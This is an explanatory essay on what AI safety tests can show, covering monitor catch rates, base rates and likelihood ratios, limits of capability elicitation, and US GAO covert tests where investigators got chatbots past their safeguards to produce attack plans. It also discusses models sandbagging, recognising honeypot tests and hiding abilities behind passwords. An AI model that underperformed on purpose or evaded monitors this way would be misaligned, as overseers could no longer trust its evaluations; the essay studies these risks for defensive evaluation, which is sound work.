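# Confirming that an input is clean and catching attacks: two different safety claims

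## Two claims a safety test can support, and the numbers behind them

Safety testing of an AI system is mostly a search for attacks on the system, harmful answers and dangerous behaviour. The results can support two different claims. A *detection claim* is that the test catches attacks or faults of a stated kind at a stated rate. A *clean claim* is that whatever passed the test, whether one input or a whole system, is free of the fault with a stated probability. The two are easy to confuse because passing a test that catches nearly everything is often good evidence that the fault is absent. The strength of that evidence also depends on numbers other than the catch rate, so a test can have an impressive figure for one claim and a weak figure for the other.

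Suppose a company puts a monitor in front of its AI assistant. The monitor scores each incoming message for how likely it is to be an attack and flags those with high scores. If a message gets a low score and reaches the assistant, what has the company learned about it?

When a monitor doesn't flag a message, we know that the message did not look enough like an attack to set off that particular monitor. That alone isn't a reason to trust the message, but other software may well treat the message as safe. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for prompt injection (attacks that plant instructions in the text a model reads), examines the case where a detector gives a real attack a low score and the system behind it treats that score as strong evidence of safety, so the attack gets through as if it had been vetted.

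Four statements tend to get tangled here:

- The inputs that the monitor flags are attacks.
- The monitor flags the attacks.
- The inputs that the monitor lets through are clean.
- The system contains no fault of this kind.

A vendor's advertised catch rate is evidence that the monitor flags attacks, but it doesn't measure how many of the flags are false alarms or how likely a passed message is to be harmless. The statement about the system is different because it covers every input the system could receive, including those nobody has tried.

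### Monitors, red teams and safety cases

A *monitor* is a classifier or model that scores inputs, outputs or actions and flags those above a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a simple monitor for large language models (LLMs). A separate model rates the safety of the LLM's answer as the LLM writes it, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the safety rating drops below a fixed threshold. The operator can then halt the answer, call in a stronger checker or hand the case to a person. The monitor can raise false alarms, which interrupt people who have done nothing wrong, or miss unsafe answers, which leaves people feeling safer than they are.

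*Red-teaming* means deliberately trying to make a system produce the harm its developers want to prevent. The attacks that red-teamers write can also be used to test monitors. Schirmer and colleagues ran their monitor on recorded conversations between red-teamers and an LLM, with an off-the-shelf safety classifier supplying the ratings, and its catch rate levelled off below 80%. If a red team tries hard and finds nothing, that may also count as evidence that the system is sound. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on production monitors that guard against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its safety rules), compares several designs by how often human red-teamers found serious vulnerabilities and by how much real traffic each design refused. The first figure is evidence about how well a design catches attacks, and the second is evidence about false alarms. An operator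 would need more than these two figures to estimate how likely a passed message is to be an attack.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The evidence can include monitor scores and red-team reports. Because most of the evidence is about particular test cases, the argument has to explain why catching the problems in those cases supports the conclusion that none, or acceptably few, remain in the system.

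### Four outcomes and the rates built from them

An input is either an attack or harmless, and the monitor either flags it or passes it. A flagged attack is a true positive, and a passed attack is a false negative, or miss. A flagged harmless input is a false positive, and a passed harmless input is a true negative.

The *catch rate* is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, which other fields call recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate. The *miss rate* is one minus the catch rate. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless inputs that the monitor flags. Medical writers usually report its complement, specificity, which is the share of healthy people whom a test correctly clears. The catch rate and the false-positive rate both depend on the *threshold*, the score at which the monitor starts flagging. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless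 inputs, so each pair of rates applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

Testers measure these rates on cases whose true label they already know, but an operator sees only the verdict and doesn't know the truth. *Questioning the “SPIN and SNOUT” rule in clinical testing* (Baeyens, Serrien and colleagues, 2019) raises the same problem with medical tests, where sensitivity and specificity give the chance of a test result in people with or without a condition, but the clinician wants the chance of the condition given the result. The operator likewise needs the *predictive values*. The positive predictive value, also called precision, is the probability that a flag is right, and the negative predictive value is the probability that a pass is right.

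A high catch rate, or sensitivity, doesn't guarantee that a test's flags are trustworthy. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that sensitivity is calculated only from people who have the disease, so it leaves out false positives, and the positive results can include any number of them. Specificity likewise leaves out missed cases.

To get from the tester's rates to the operator's probabilities takes one more number, the *base rate*, which is the share of all inputs that are attacks before anyone applies a test. Write b for the base rate, c for the catch rate and f for the false-positive rate. Bayes' theorem then gives:

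Probability that a flag is right = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

Probability that a pass is right = (1 − b)(1 − f) / ((1 − b)(1 − f) + b(1 − c))

The same calculation is simpler with odds. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the odds of attack are 1 to 9,999. A *likelihood ratio* is the factor by which a result changes those odds. For a flag, it is c/f, the rate at which the monitor flags attacks divided by the rate at which it flags harmless inputs. For a pass, it is (1 − c)/(1 − f), the corresponding ratio of pass rates. Multiplying the odds before the test by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it. A ratio of 1 means that the result carries no information.

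Likelihood ratios are better suited than predictive values to judging a single message. Grimes and Schulz (2005), in *Refining clinical diagnosis with likelihood ratios*, point out that predictive values describe a test in a given population, whereas a doctor can apply a likelihood ratio to an individual patient, starting from that patient's own odds of disease.

### A million inputs

Suppose a monitor reads 1,000,000 inputs, of which 100 are attacks. It catches 90% of the attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors for LLM agents, also measures catch rates at a 1% false-positive rate, because deployed detectors see far more harmless inputs than attacks and so need to perform well with few false alarms.

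| | Attacks | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Passed | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,089 flagged inputs, 90 are attacks, or about 0.9%. The monitor raises 111 false alarms for every attack it catches, even though it correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 99% of harmless inputs. This happens because there are ten thousand times as many harmless inputs as attacks, so the 1% of harmless inputs it wrongly flags far outnumber the 90% of attacks it catches.

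The passes are right far more often by comparison, but mainly because attacks are rare. Of the 989,911 inputs the monitor passed, 989,901 are clean, or about 99.999%. A monitor that flagged nothing would pass all one million inputs, of which 999,900 are clean, so it would score 99.99%.

Before the test, the odds of attack were 1 to 9,999. After a pass, they are 1 to about 98,990. The likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.101, so a pass cuts the odds roughly tenfold. That is stronger evidence than most people would expect from seeing the probability that the input is clean rise from 99.99% to about 99.999%.

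The percentage of passed messages that are clean is also a poor way to tell monitors apart. If the catch rate fell to 50% and nothing else changed, 99.995% of passed messages would still be clean. A vendor could truthfully advertise that more than 99.99% of passed messages are harmless, even if the product missed half of all attacks. The likelihood ratio shows the weakness, since a pass from this monitor only halves the odds that a message is an attack.

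If someone targets the company and one input in ten is an attack, about 91% of the original monitor's flags are right, and about 1.1% of the inputs it passes are attacks. The monitor's two rates and both likelihood ratios are unchanged. Anyone still using the old "99.999% clean" figure would underestimate the share of attacks among passed inputs by a factor of about a thousand.

These figures are far from showing that no attacks got through. In the original example, each passed input is almost certainly clean, yet ten attacks got through. With a 99% catch rate, the expected number would still be one per million inputs. If one successful attack is a disaster, the operator cares more about that number than about the high probability that any single message is clean.

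### The base-rate effect in real monitors

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection in computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. The base rate is then 2 in 100,000. If a detector catches every intrusion, about two thirds of its alarms are real at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, but only about 2% are real at 1 in 1,000. Cutting the catch rate from 100% to 70% at the lower false-positive rate only reduces the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%, so that share depends much more on the false-positive rate than on the catch rate. Axelsson expected the site's lone security officer to learn to ignore the alarms.

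Axelsson also wrote that an operator wants an alarm to indicate a real intrusion and the absence of an alarm to mean there is nothing to worry about. The formula for the second "raises no cause for concern", since the probability that there is no intrusion when there is no alarm stays close to 1 whatever the catch rate. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Because this probability would be close to 1 even if the detector caught nothing, a high value can't be evidence that the detector works.

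Measurements from working security teams roughly match what the arithmetic predicts. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of how security teams prune their alert rules, cites one operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01% corresponded to true attacks, or about two to thirteen a day. The other alerts were not all mistakes, since 27% were failed attack attempts and 49% correctly matched activity that turned out to have a business reason.

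Tests of AI monitors have tended to hide the problem by using far too many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the records of LLM agents, which are models that carry out tasks through tools such as mail clients and payment services. In the test sets that mixed attacks or anomalies with normal cases, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied the share. Abbasi and colleagues then calculated how several detectors would perform if 2% of sessions were attacks. A simple statistical model that they trained themselves would produce about twelve false alerts for every true one. They also ran AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks an LLM whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user never set, using two different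 LLMs as the judge.

*StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar projection for monitors of coding agents, at a base rate of 8.1%. It compares StaticGuard, which matches agents' actions against 847 text patterns, with LLMJudge, which has an LLM assess each step. The table below gives the published rates for all of these. The last two columns are calculated from those rates using the formulas above.

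| Monitor | Base rate | Catch rate | False-positive rate | Flags that are right | Passes that are attacks | Likelihood ratio of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model (Abbasi and colleagues) | 2% | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 0.58% | 0.28 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 (Abbasi and colleagues) | 2% | 90.0% | 17.3% | 9.6% | 0.25% | 0.12 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Abbasi and colleagues) | 2% | 88.3% | 3.8% | 32.0% | 0.25% | 0.12 |
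| StaticGuard (Felicia and colleagues) | 8.1% | 86.1% | 77.8% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 0.63 |
| LLMJudge (Felicia and colleagues) | 8.1% | 95.4% | 5.6% | 60% | 0.43% | 0.05 |

In the two AlignmentCheck rows, switching the LLM cut the false-positive rate from 17.3% to 3.8% and made a flag more than three times as likely to be right. A pass cuts the odds of attack about eightfold with either LLM, so the switch made the alerts much better but did not strengthen the claim that an input is clean.

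The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless session, which a single column doesn't show. The statistical model flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the "hard negatives", harmless sessions that the benchmark's makers included as difficult cases. With the attack rate held at 2%, Abbasi and colleagues put the share of correct flags at 11.7% if the harmless sessions are all ordinary and 3.9% if they are all hard negatives.

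The same effect occurs outside security. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for AI tools that check whether citations are genuine, reports that 4% of the flags from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 are correct when 2% of citations are bad. In this benchmark, the ranking of the tools stays the same when the base rate changes. A benchmark with an unrealistic mix of good and bad citations can therefore still show which checker is better, but not whether any of them is good enough to use.

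### Ruling in and ruling out

Medical students learn the shortcut that a positive result on a highly specific test rules a disease in (SpPIn) and a negative result on a highly sensitive test rules it out (SnNOut). The logic is sound up to a point. If a test catches almost everyone who is ill, a negative result is strong evidence that a person is healthy. An operator applying the shortcut to a monitor would trust its flags when its false-positive rate is very low and trust its passes when its catch rate is very high.

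Pewsner, Battaglia and colleagues (2004), in *Ruling a diagnosis in or out with “SpPIn” and “SnNOut”*, re-examined the studies behind tests that textbooks and websites had recommended on this basis, and found that several did not justify the recommendation. One was a set of clinical criteria for Alzheimer's disease with a sensitivity of 93%, which by the shortcut should rule the disease out. But its specificity was only 23%, so most healthy people also tested positive. The likelihood ratio of a negative result was a modest 0.3, and in the population studied, a patient with a negative result still had a 25% chance of having the disease. StaticGuard, a software test, has the same problem. It catches 86% of rogue agents, but it rarely leaves anything unflagged, so the absence of a flag is very weak evidence that an agent is safe.

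The starting odds also matter for ruling a condition in. A third heart sound is 99% specific for heart failure, and hearing one multiplies the odds that the patient has it by 18. In general practice, where 16% of the patients studied had heart failure, that raises the probability to 77%, which Pewsner and colleagues thought too low to settle the diagnosis. In a clinic where half the patients have heart failure, the same sound raises the probability to 95%.

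*The accuracy of diagnostic ultrasound imaging for musculoskeletal soft tissue pathology* follows a medical rule of thumb that treats a likelihood ratio above 10 as strong evidence for ruling a diagnosis in and a ratio below 0.1 as strong evidence for ruling it out. In the example of the million inputs, a flag has a ratio of 90, far above the threshold for ruling in an attack, yet more than 99% of flags are false alarms. A pass has a ratio of 0.101, which just misses the threshold for ruling an attack out, even though 99.999% of passes are clean. The rule measures the strength of the evidence, but the probability of an attack also depends on how common attacks are among the inputs. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) equates the mistake of reading a large ratio as a probable hit with the prosecutor's fallacy in criminal trials, since the prior odds can overwhelm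 any fixed ratio when targets are rare enough.

A test's measured rates also depend on the cases used to measure them. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) gives the pulsing of the retinal veins as an example of a sign that rules out raised pressure in the skull. In the study it cites, all 43 patients with high pressure lacked the pulse, for a sensitivity of 100%. Pewsner and colleagues had objected to this example because the study compared patients known to have high pressure with people nobody suspected of having it. Leaving out borderline cases tends to make a test look more accurate than it is, and the same applies to a monitor tested only on blatant attacks and plainly innocent messages.

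How low the remaining risk must be is a separate judgement that can't be calculated. Pewsner and colleagues described two tests that each left about a 3% chance of disease after a negative result. They accepted 3% as low enough to rule out early kidney damage in diabetic patients, who have regular repeat tests anyway. They wanted a scan before ruling out fluid in the abdomen, because it is often a sign of serious illness. Anyone claiming that an input to an AI system is clean needs to make the same kind of decision, preferably before seeing the results.

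All of these calculations assume that somebody has measured the catch rate on relevant cases, and often nobody has. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines security scanners for "skills", add-on packages that extend what AI agents can do. No one has published a catch rate for any scanner on the paper's collection of skills, so we can't put an upper limit on how many dangerous skills received a clean verdict. In the paper's words, "Clean means nothing objected." *Peer Pressure* (2026), which trains AI models to attack and defend computer code, did check some of its clean verdicts. Its automated probes test each code change for certain classes of weakness, and a change counts as clean if no probe flags it. Reviewers examined 60 of these clean changes by hand and judged that 2 arguably weakened the code. Both weaknesses belonged to classes that no probe tested for.

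## The view that testing shows faults but never their absence

Some people hold that no test can support a clean claim about a whole system, however good its detection figures are. "This chatbot never gives out bomb-making instructions" is a statement about every conversation anyone could have with the chatbot. One conversation in which it gives out the instructions disproves the statement, but a thousand refusals don't prove it, because the next conversation might go differently.

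Programmers know this argument from the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example was a circuit in his university's computer that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years, even at tens of microseconds each. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of them in its working life, but its users needed every one to be right because nobody could know in advance which ones would come up. Testing a sample might miss whole classes of critical multiplications.

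The problem gets worse as programs grow. Dijkstra estimated that if a program has N components, each correct with probability p, the whole program is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. For 1,000 components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

Dijkstra's argument applies to a mechanism that we treat as a black box. He still thought correctness could be shown, and he wanted programmers to look inside the box and write programs whose structure makes a convincing demonstration possible. Dijkstra (1972) was even blunter about testing alone in *The Humble Programmer*, calling it "hopelessly inadequate" for showing that a program has no bugs.

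*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, a newsletter essay on the remark, lists a few exceptions. If a function accepts only a small number of inputs, a tester can try them all. If users only care about dates within 10,000 years of today, testing every one of those dates is enough. A tester can also divide the inputs into classes, prove that a function that is right for one member of a class is right for all of them, and then test one member of each class.

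None of this helps much with a chatbot. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^40 ten-word strings, and real prompts can run to thousands of words. A model that refuses one wording of a request may comply with another, so testers can't assume that a result for one wording holds for the rest. Chatbots also usually generate words partly at random, so a prompt that passes a test once can fail when the test is repeated.

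### Lower bounds without upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, apply the same asymmetry to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computers. When a model completes a task, they argue, it shows that it can do at least that much. This sets a lower bound on its capabilities, which may be far below what it can really do. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, we can expect a similar score on other questions from the same set. But real attackers don't draw their tasks from the set, and the model may do much better when they use it. Developers therefore know that their security has to cover more than the tests showed, but they don't know how much more.

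To call a model safe, a developer needs an upper bound on its abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations can't supply one, mainly because of the limits of *elicitation*, the effort to bring out abilities that a model has but doesn't show by default. Testers have no principled way to tell when they have seen the best a model can do. The model may later succeed at a task it used to fail if someone else trains it further, gives it better tools or finds a new way of working with it.

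Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that measures how well models find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a new *scaffold*, the software that supplies a model's tools and organises its work. With it, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so 5% was far below the limit of what it could do. We can't infer from one case how often low scores are this misleading, but Barnett and Thiergart add that scores on other benchmarks often climb steadily while the underlying model stays the same.

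A model may also learn missing skills from material it encounters during a task. It could narrowly fail every component of a dangerous task in testing and still learn enough while working to complete the whole task. And testers look only for abilities they have thought of. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that a language model with genomic data in its training might spot biological threats that human experts would miss.

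AI safety researchers sometimes call a prompt that gets a model to complete a task an existence proof, and say that showing the model can't do the task would take a completeness proof. That proof would have to cover every reasonable prompt, and there are too many to search. In practice, people who conclude that a model can't do something are assuming, without saying so, that the testers tried as hard as anyone will after release, which is rarely plausible. If one prompt in a million brings out the dangerous behaviour, a team that tries 10,000 prompts will probably see nothing, while users who send 100 million will see it about a hundred times.

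Barnett and Thiergart allow an exception for misuse by people, where testers only have to be better than attackers at getting the model to do dangerous work. They might manage this with access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or the freedom to *fine-tune* the model (train it further on a narrow task). The advantage disappears if somebody steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it. Barnett and Thiergart think testers could meet these conditions in principle but don't now.

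They make no such exception for a model that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no human managed to bring out, or do badly on purpose when it recognises a test. Some testers set up *honeypots*, situations in which a model could apparently do harm without anyone noticing. A model that tries to do harm in one is misaligned, but a model that behaves well may be safe or may have recognised the test.

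Developers also use null results to predict what the next model will be able to do. If today's model lacks the simpler skills they expect to come before a dangerous ability, they assume a somewhat larger model will lack that ability too. Barnett and Thiergart object that the simpler skills and the dangerous ability could arrive together, in which case developers would get no warning.

### Four covert tests of chatbots

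In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, released the results of covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, all four produced information that could help someone plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. Two gave information about an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties, and two about attacks on the electrical grid. Each chatbot's safeguards activated during the testing, but the investigators got past them every time.

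Four tests is a very small number. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to one of the two scenarios and tested it once. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, adds that GAO planned to end a test when the chatbot produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

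But one test is enough to refute a universal claim. Anyone who said in spring 2026 that the safeguards on one of these chatbots would always stop such a request was wrong. The tests also show how easily a null result can mislead. By Brinsa's account, the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four chatbots. If they had stopped there, they would have recorded a clean result for each product, even though a more persistent tester got past the safeguards within hours.

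The tests don't show how often this happens. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. Pooling the four attempts would raise the lower figure to about 40%, but only by treating the four products and two scenarios as if they were the same. Even then, the figure would describe GAO's investigators working towards a goal for hours. It wouldn't measure what share of ordinary conversations go wrong or how many would-be attackers would keep trying. The tests also can't be used to rank the products, because no chatbot faced both scenarios and GAO didn't publish which chatbot gave which result.

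The failure rate also depends on what we count. Brinsa reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses and judged that three of them, or about 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. If we count whole tests instead, ChatGPT failed one out of one. GAO's Kevin Walsh describes a similar exchange in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals and a third were redirected towards something less harmful. Walsh replied that GAO still "got the nefarious information that we were after". An attacker needs only a few useful answers, so a model can have a low failure rate per response and still fail every test.

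### Establishing a single failure

Finding a fault can be harder than the asymmetry suggests. A multiplier's wrong product is clearly a fault, but when a chatbot produces an alarming plan, somebody has to judge whether the plan would work, whether the chatbot would produce it again and how much it added to what the user could already find. When a fallible grader decides what counts as a fault, tests can report false ones, so the claim in the newsletter essay on Dijkstra's remark that tests can miss bugs but don't report false ones no longer holds.

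To grade the information, GAO's investigators consulted experts, including a bomb squad commander, and visited suggested sites. They found mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one plan had roads in the wrong place and that high walls at another site would have made the targets hard to see. Brinsa quotes GAO as defining information as viable if a person "would likely be able to carry out plans" made with it. That is a weaker claim than that the attack would succeed, and GAO acknowledged that it couldn't verify every step.

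The results are harder to reproduce. GAO ran each test once and kept the prompts out of its report for safety reasons. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it couldn't verify the findings, although it didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. Google said that GAO had tested earlier models. If someone repeated the tests today and got no harmful content, the companies might have fixed the weakness or GAO might have been lucky the first time, and one run per chatbot isn't enough to tell which.

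GAO says the information wasn't new, but that the chatbots turned it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. A single bad output can establish that the safeguards failed, but properly measuring how much more dangerous the chatbot made its user would take a comparison group of people with the same skills and a search engine but no chatbot.

### When failed elicitation does bound risk

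*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, takes a less absolute position than Barnett and Thiergart, treating the effectiveness of elicitation as "a messy empirical question". Barnett and Thiergart want to know the most that a model could do, while Redwood Research wants an upper limit on the model's score on a particular measure of harm in a particular deployment. To set that limit, testers only need to draw out at least as much of the model's ability as the deployment will, even if better elicitation is possible.

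Testers replace the person or model they don't trust with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. If the stand-in can't cause the harm, the original shouldn't be able to either.

When the danger comes from human users, a red team stands in for the attackers. Redwood Research imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors probably outnumber the terrorists, are likely to be more skilled and can read the same published research. This is fairly straightforward to check by comparing the two groups' labour and skills. But the comparison only holds while the deployment stays the same. The developer has to repeat the tests as methods for getting more out of models improve, and it can act on the results only if the model is still secure on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, the red team would have to stand in for the entire machine-learning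 research community, which no developer can arrange.

GAO's tests work as a rough check on this condition. According to Brinsa, the investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, and they still got through in under 12 hours. If a company's own red team had found nothing similar, it wasn't a good enough stand-in. (The companies may, of course, have known about the weakness and accepted it.)

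A model can also be dangerous because it does worse in tests than it will in use. It may be *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose to look safer. It may still be somewhat reluctant to do harm, or it may imitate how a human would do the task when another way would suit it better. To try to bring out the model's full ability, a developer can prompt a "helpful-only" version, which has learned to comply with requests instead of refusing them, or fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The table lists the main conditions for these methods and for red teams.

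| Condition | How a developer could support it | When it is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| The red team is at least as capable as the attackers | Compare numbers, skills and access | The attackers are states, or the weights are public |
| The deployment stays the same between tests | Keep the model secure and repeat the tests as methods improve | The model has left the developer's servers |
| Helpful-only training removes most causes of underperformance | List the causes and include some dangerous tasks in the training | The model underperforms only on a few important tasks |
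| The model isn't sandbagging | Look for breaks in the trend from smaller models, or easy tasks that it oddly fails | Nobody knows how well the model ought to do |
| A model that underperforms in the test also does so in training | Draw training and test tasks at random from one large pool | There are only a few tasks |
| Training penalises underperformance | Have people spend much longer on grading than the model spends on the task | People can't recognise or demonstrate the model's best work |
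| Training removes the underperformance that it penalises | Try the method on models built to underperform | The ability is one that nobody has managed to bring out |

The conditions about training are the hardest to check. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains a model on five and tests it on the other five. The model does badly at one of the test tasks, colluding with another AI model. It may be unable to collude, or it may be able to but underperform on that task alone because it matters most. In the second case, training on the first five tasks may have done nothing to prevent the underperformance.

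Learning from human examples can also lower a model's score. Redwood Research notes that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model that learns from human demonstrations may therefore learn a strategy that suits it badly, and its score will then understate what it can do, even if the model is no better than people overall.

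Developers can test their elicitation methods on a *positive control*, a case they know contains the fault. They train a model to hide an ability unless the prompt includes a password, then see whether their usual methods recover the ability without the password. If the methods work on several models that hide abilities in different ways, that is decent evidence that they can find hidden abilities. However, these models were trained to underperform, and a model that came to do so on its own might respond differently. Developers also can't build a control for an ability they have never seen.

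The two sides disagree less about human misuse than they seem to. Both accept that a null result can bound the risk if the testers are more capable than the attackers and the weights stay secure. On a model's own hidden abilities, Redwood Research rejects the claim that testing can never rule them out and lists conditions under which it can, but several of these conditions get harder to verify as models become more capable. Redwood also judged that models of the time could barely sandbag, and developers would have to revisit that judgement with every new model.

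### The charge that the view proves too much

Testing can give us evidence that a fault is absent, even when it can't prove it. Taken literally, the view that testing never shows absence would make every test that found no fault worthless. We would have no more reason to trust a model that had resisted a skilled red team for a year than one nobody had tested, because either might still fail. The same would go for car brakes, which no manufacturer tests on every journey a driver could make. Hardly anyone believes that such tests are worthless, and Dijkstra's remark doesn't imply it.

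Programmers have long argued about this view. Brucker (2016), in *Dijkstra's Aircraft*, questions the habit of quoting the remark to present mathematical verification as the ideal and testing as a necessary evil. The newsletter essay draws a milder lesson, which is to avoid blind confidence in tests, combine several methods and make claims carefully. Barnett and Thiergart also stop short of the literal version, writing that a failure to elicit a capability does not "on its own provide strong evidence" that the capability is missing. That leaves room for weak evidence, and for stronger evidence if we know more about the test.

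A defender can give up the literal version of this view and still make much of the same argument, because the value of a null result depends on how likely the test was to find the fault if it was there. In the CyberSecEval case, the first set-up missed 95% of the buffer overflows that the model could in fact exploit, and people learned this only because another team got better results. Testers can't directly measure the miss rate for an ability that nobody has yet got a model to show. They can estimate it from faults they already know how to find, but only by assuming that unknown faults are no harder to find.

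## The view that a clean result is evidence of measurable weight

A *null result*, in which testers look for a fault and find none, makes some failure rates very implausible, and we can calculate which ones. On this view, a claim that an input is clean can be stronger or weaker, and anyone who makes one should be able to give the number that supports it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to a share p of prompts of a certain kind, and testers try n of these prompts independently. Each prompt passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

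(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 clean trials and about 0.1% after 3,000.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this *rule of three* to doctors in their 1983 paper *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb because of a damaged blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in one series and 12% in another.

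The 95% means that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time if the true rate were above the bound. It is easily misread as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the bound, but that chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) works through a case in which none of 167 patients reacted badly to a new contrast agent, a substance that makes medical scans clearer. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. But the old agent caused serious reactions in only 0.15% of patients, and it would be odd to ignore that. Starting from the belief that the new agent was probably about as risky, with a 5% chance that its risk was above 0.75%, Winkler and colleagues arrived at a 95% upper limit of 0.11%. The developer of a new version of a familiar chatbot may have a similar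 record to start from, but nobody has one for an ability that no model has shown before.

Using the upper bound isn't always the cautious choice either. The newborn daughter of one of these authors was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder below 2%, while using the authors' best estimate of that rate put it at about 5%. An operator who assumes the worst plausible false-positive rate for a monitor will likewise put too little trust in its alarms.

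The rule also doesn't limit how many failures the next batch of tests will contain. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, criticise people who interpret it to mean that three is a reasonable upper limit for future events. If the true failure rate equals the bound, another sample of the same size will contain more than three failures about 35% of the time.

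### What 520 clean prompts are worth

AdvBench, a widely used public benchmark, has 520 prompts that ask for harmful content. If a model gives no harmful answers, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass the whole benchmark 59% of the time, because 0.999^520 is about 0.59. A clean run makes a rate of 1% very unlikely, since such a model would pass only 0.5% of the time. But it is almost no evidence against a rate of one in 1,000, which would produce about a thousand harmful answers over a million similar requests.

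Kaur, a researcher at APIsec Research Labs, wants to know how far a clean run should shift someone's opinion. The calculation compares two hypotheses. If the risk is elevated, the model's harm rate is p, and if the risk is acceptable, the rate is some fraction r of p. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a harm. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is then:

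Λ₀ = [(1 − p) / (1 − rp)]^n

This is a likelihood ratio, like that of a monitor's pass, but for a whole model instead of one message. With 520 prompts and candidate rates of one in 1,000 and one in 2,000, it is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds that the model was the riskier kind would now put the chance at 44%.

To get a ratio as low as some target τ, testers need enough clean prompts to satisfy:

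n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − rp)] ≈ −ln τ / (p(1 − r))

Cutting the odds tenfold takes 458 clean prompts if the elevated rate is one in 100, 4,602 if it is one in 1,000 and 46,049 if it is one in 10,000.

Testers can't afford unlimited prompts, so Kaur turns the formula round. If N is the largest number they can run, the lowest harm rate at which a clean result can meet the target is:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

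Kaur's two theorems show that above this boundary some feasible number of clean prompts will meet the target, while below it no feasible number will, however varied the prompts are. With 100,000 prompts and the modest target of halving the odds, the boundary is near one in 72,000. For a hundredfold reduction, it is near one in 11,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is rarer than the boundary, since nobody has good measurements of those rates. But if one is, a bigger benchmark won't help, and the developer needs another kind of evidence.

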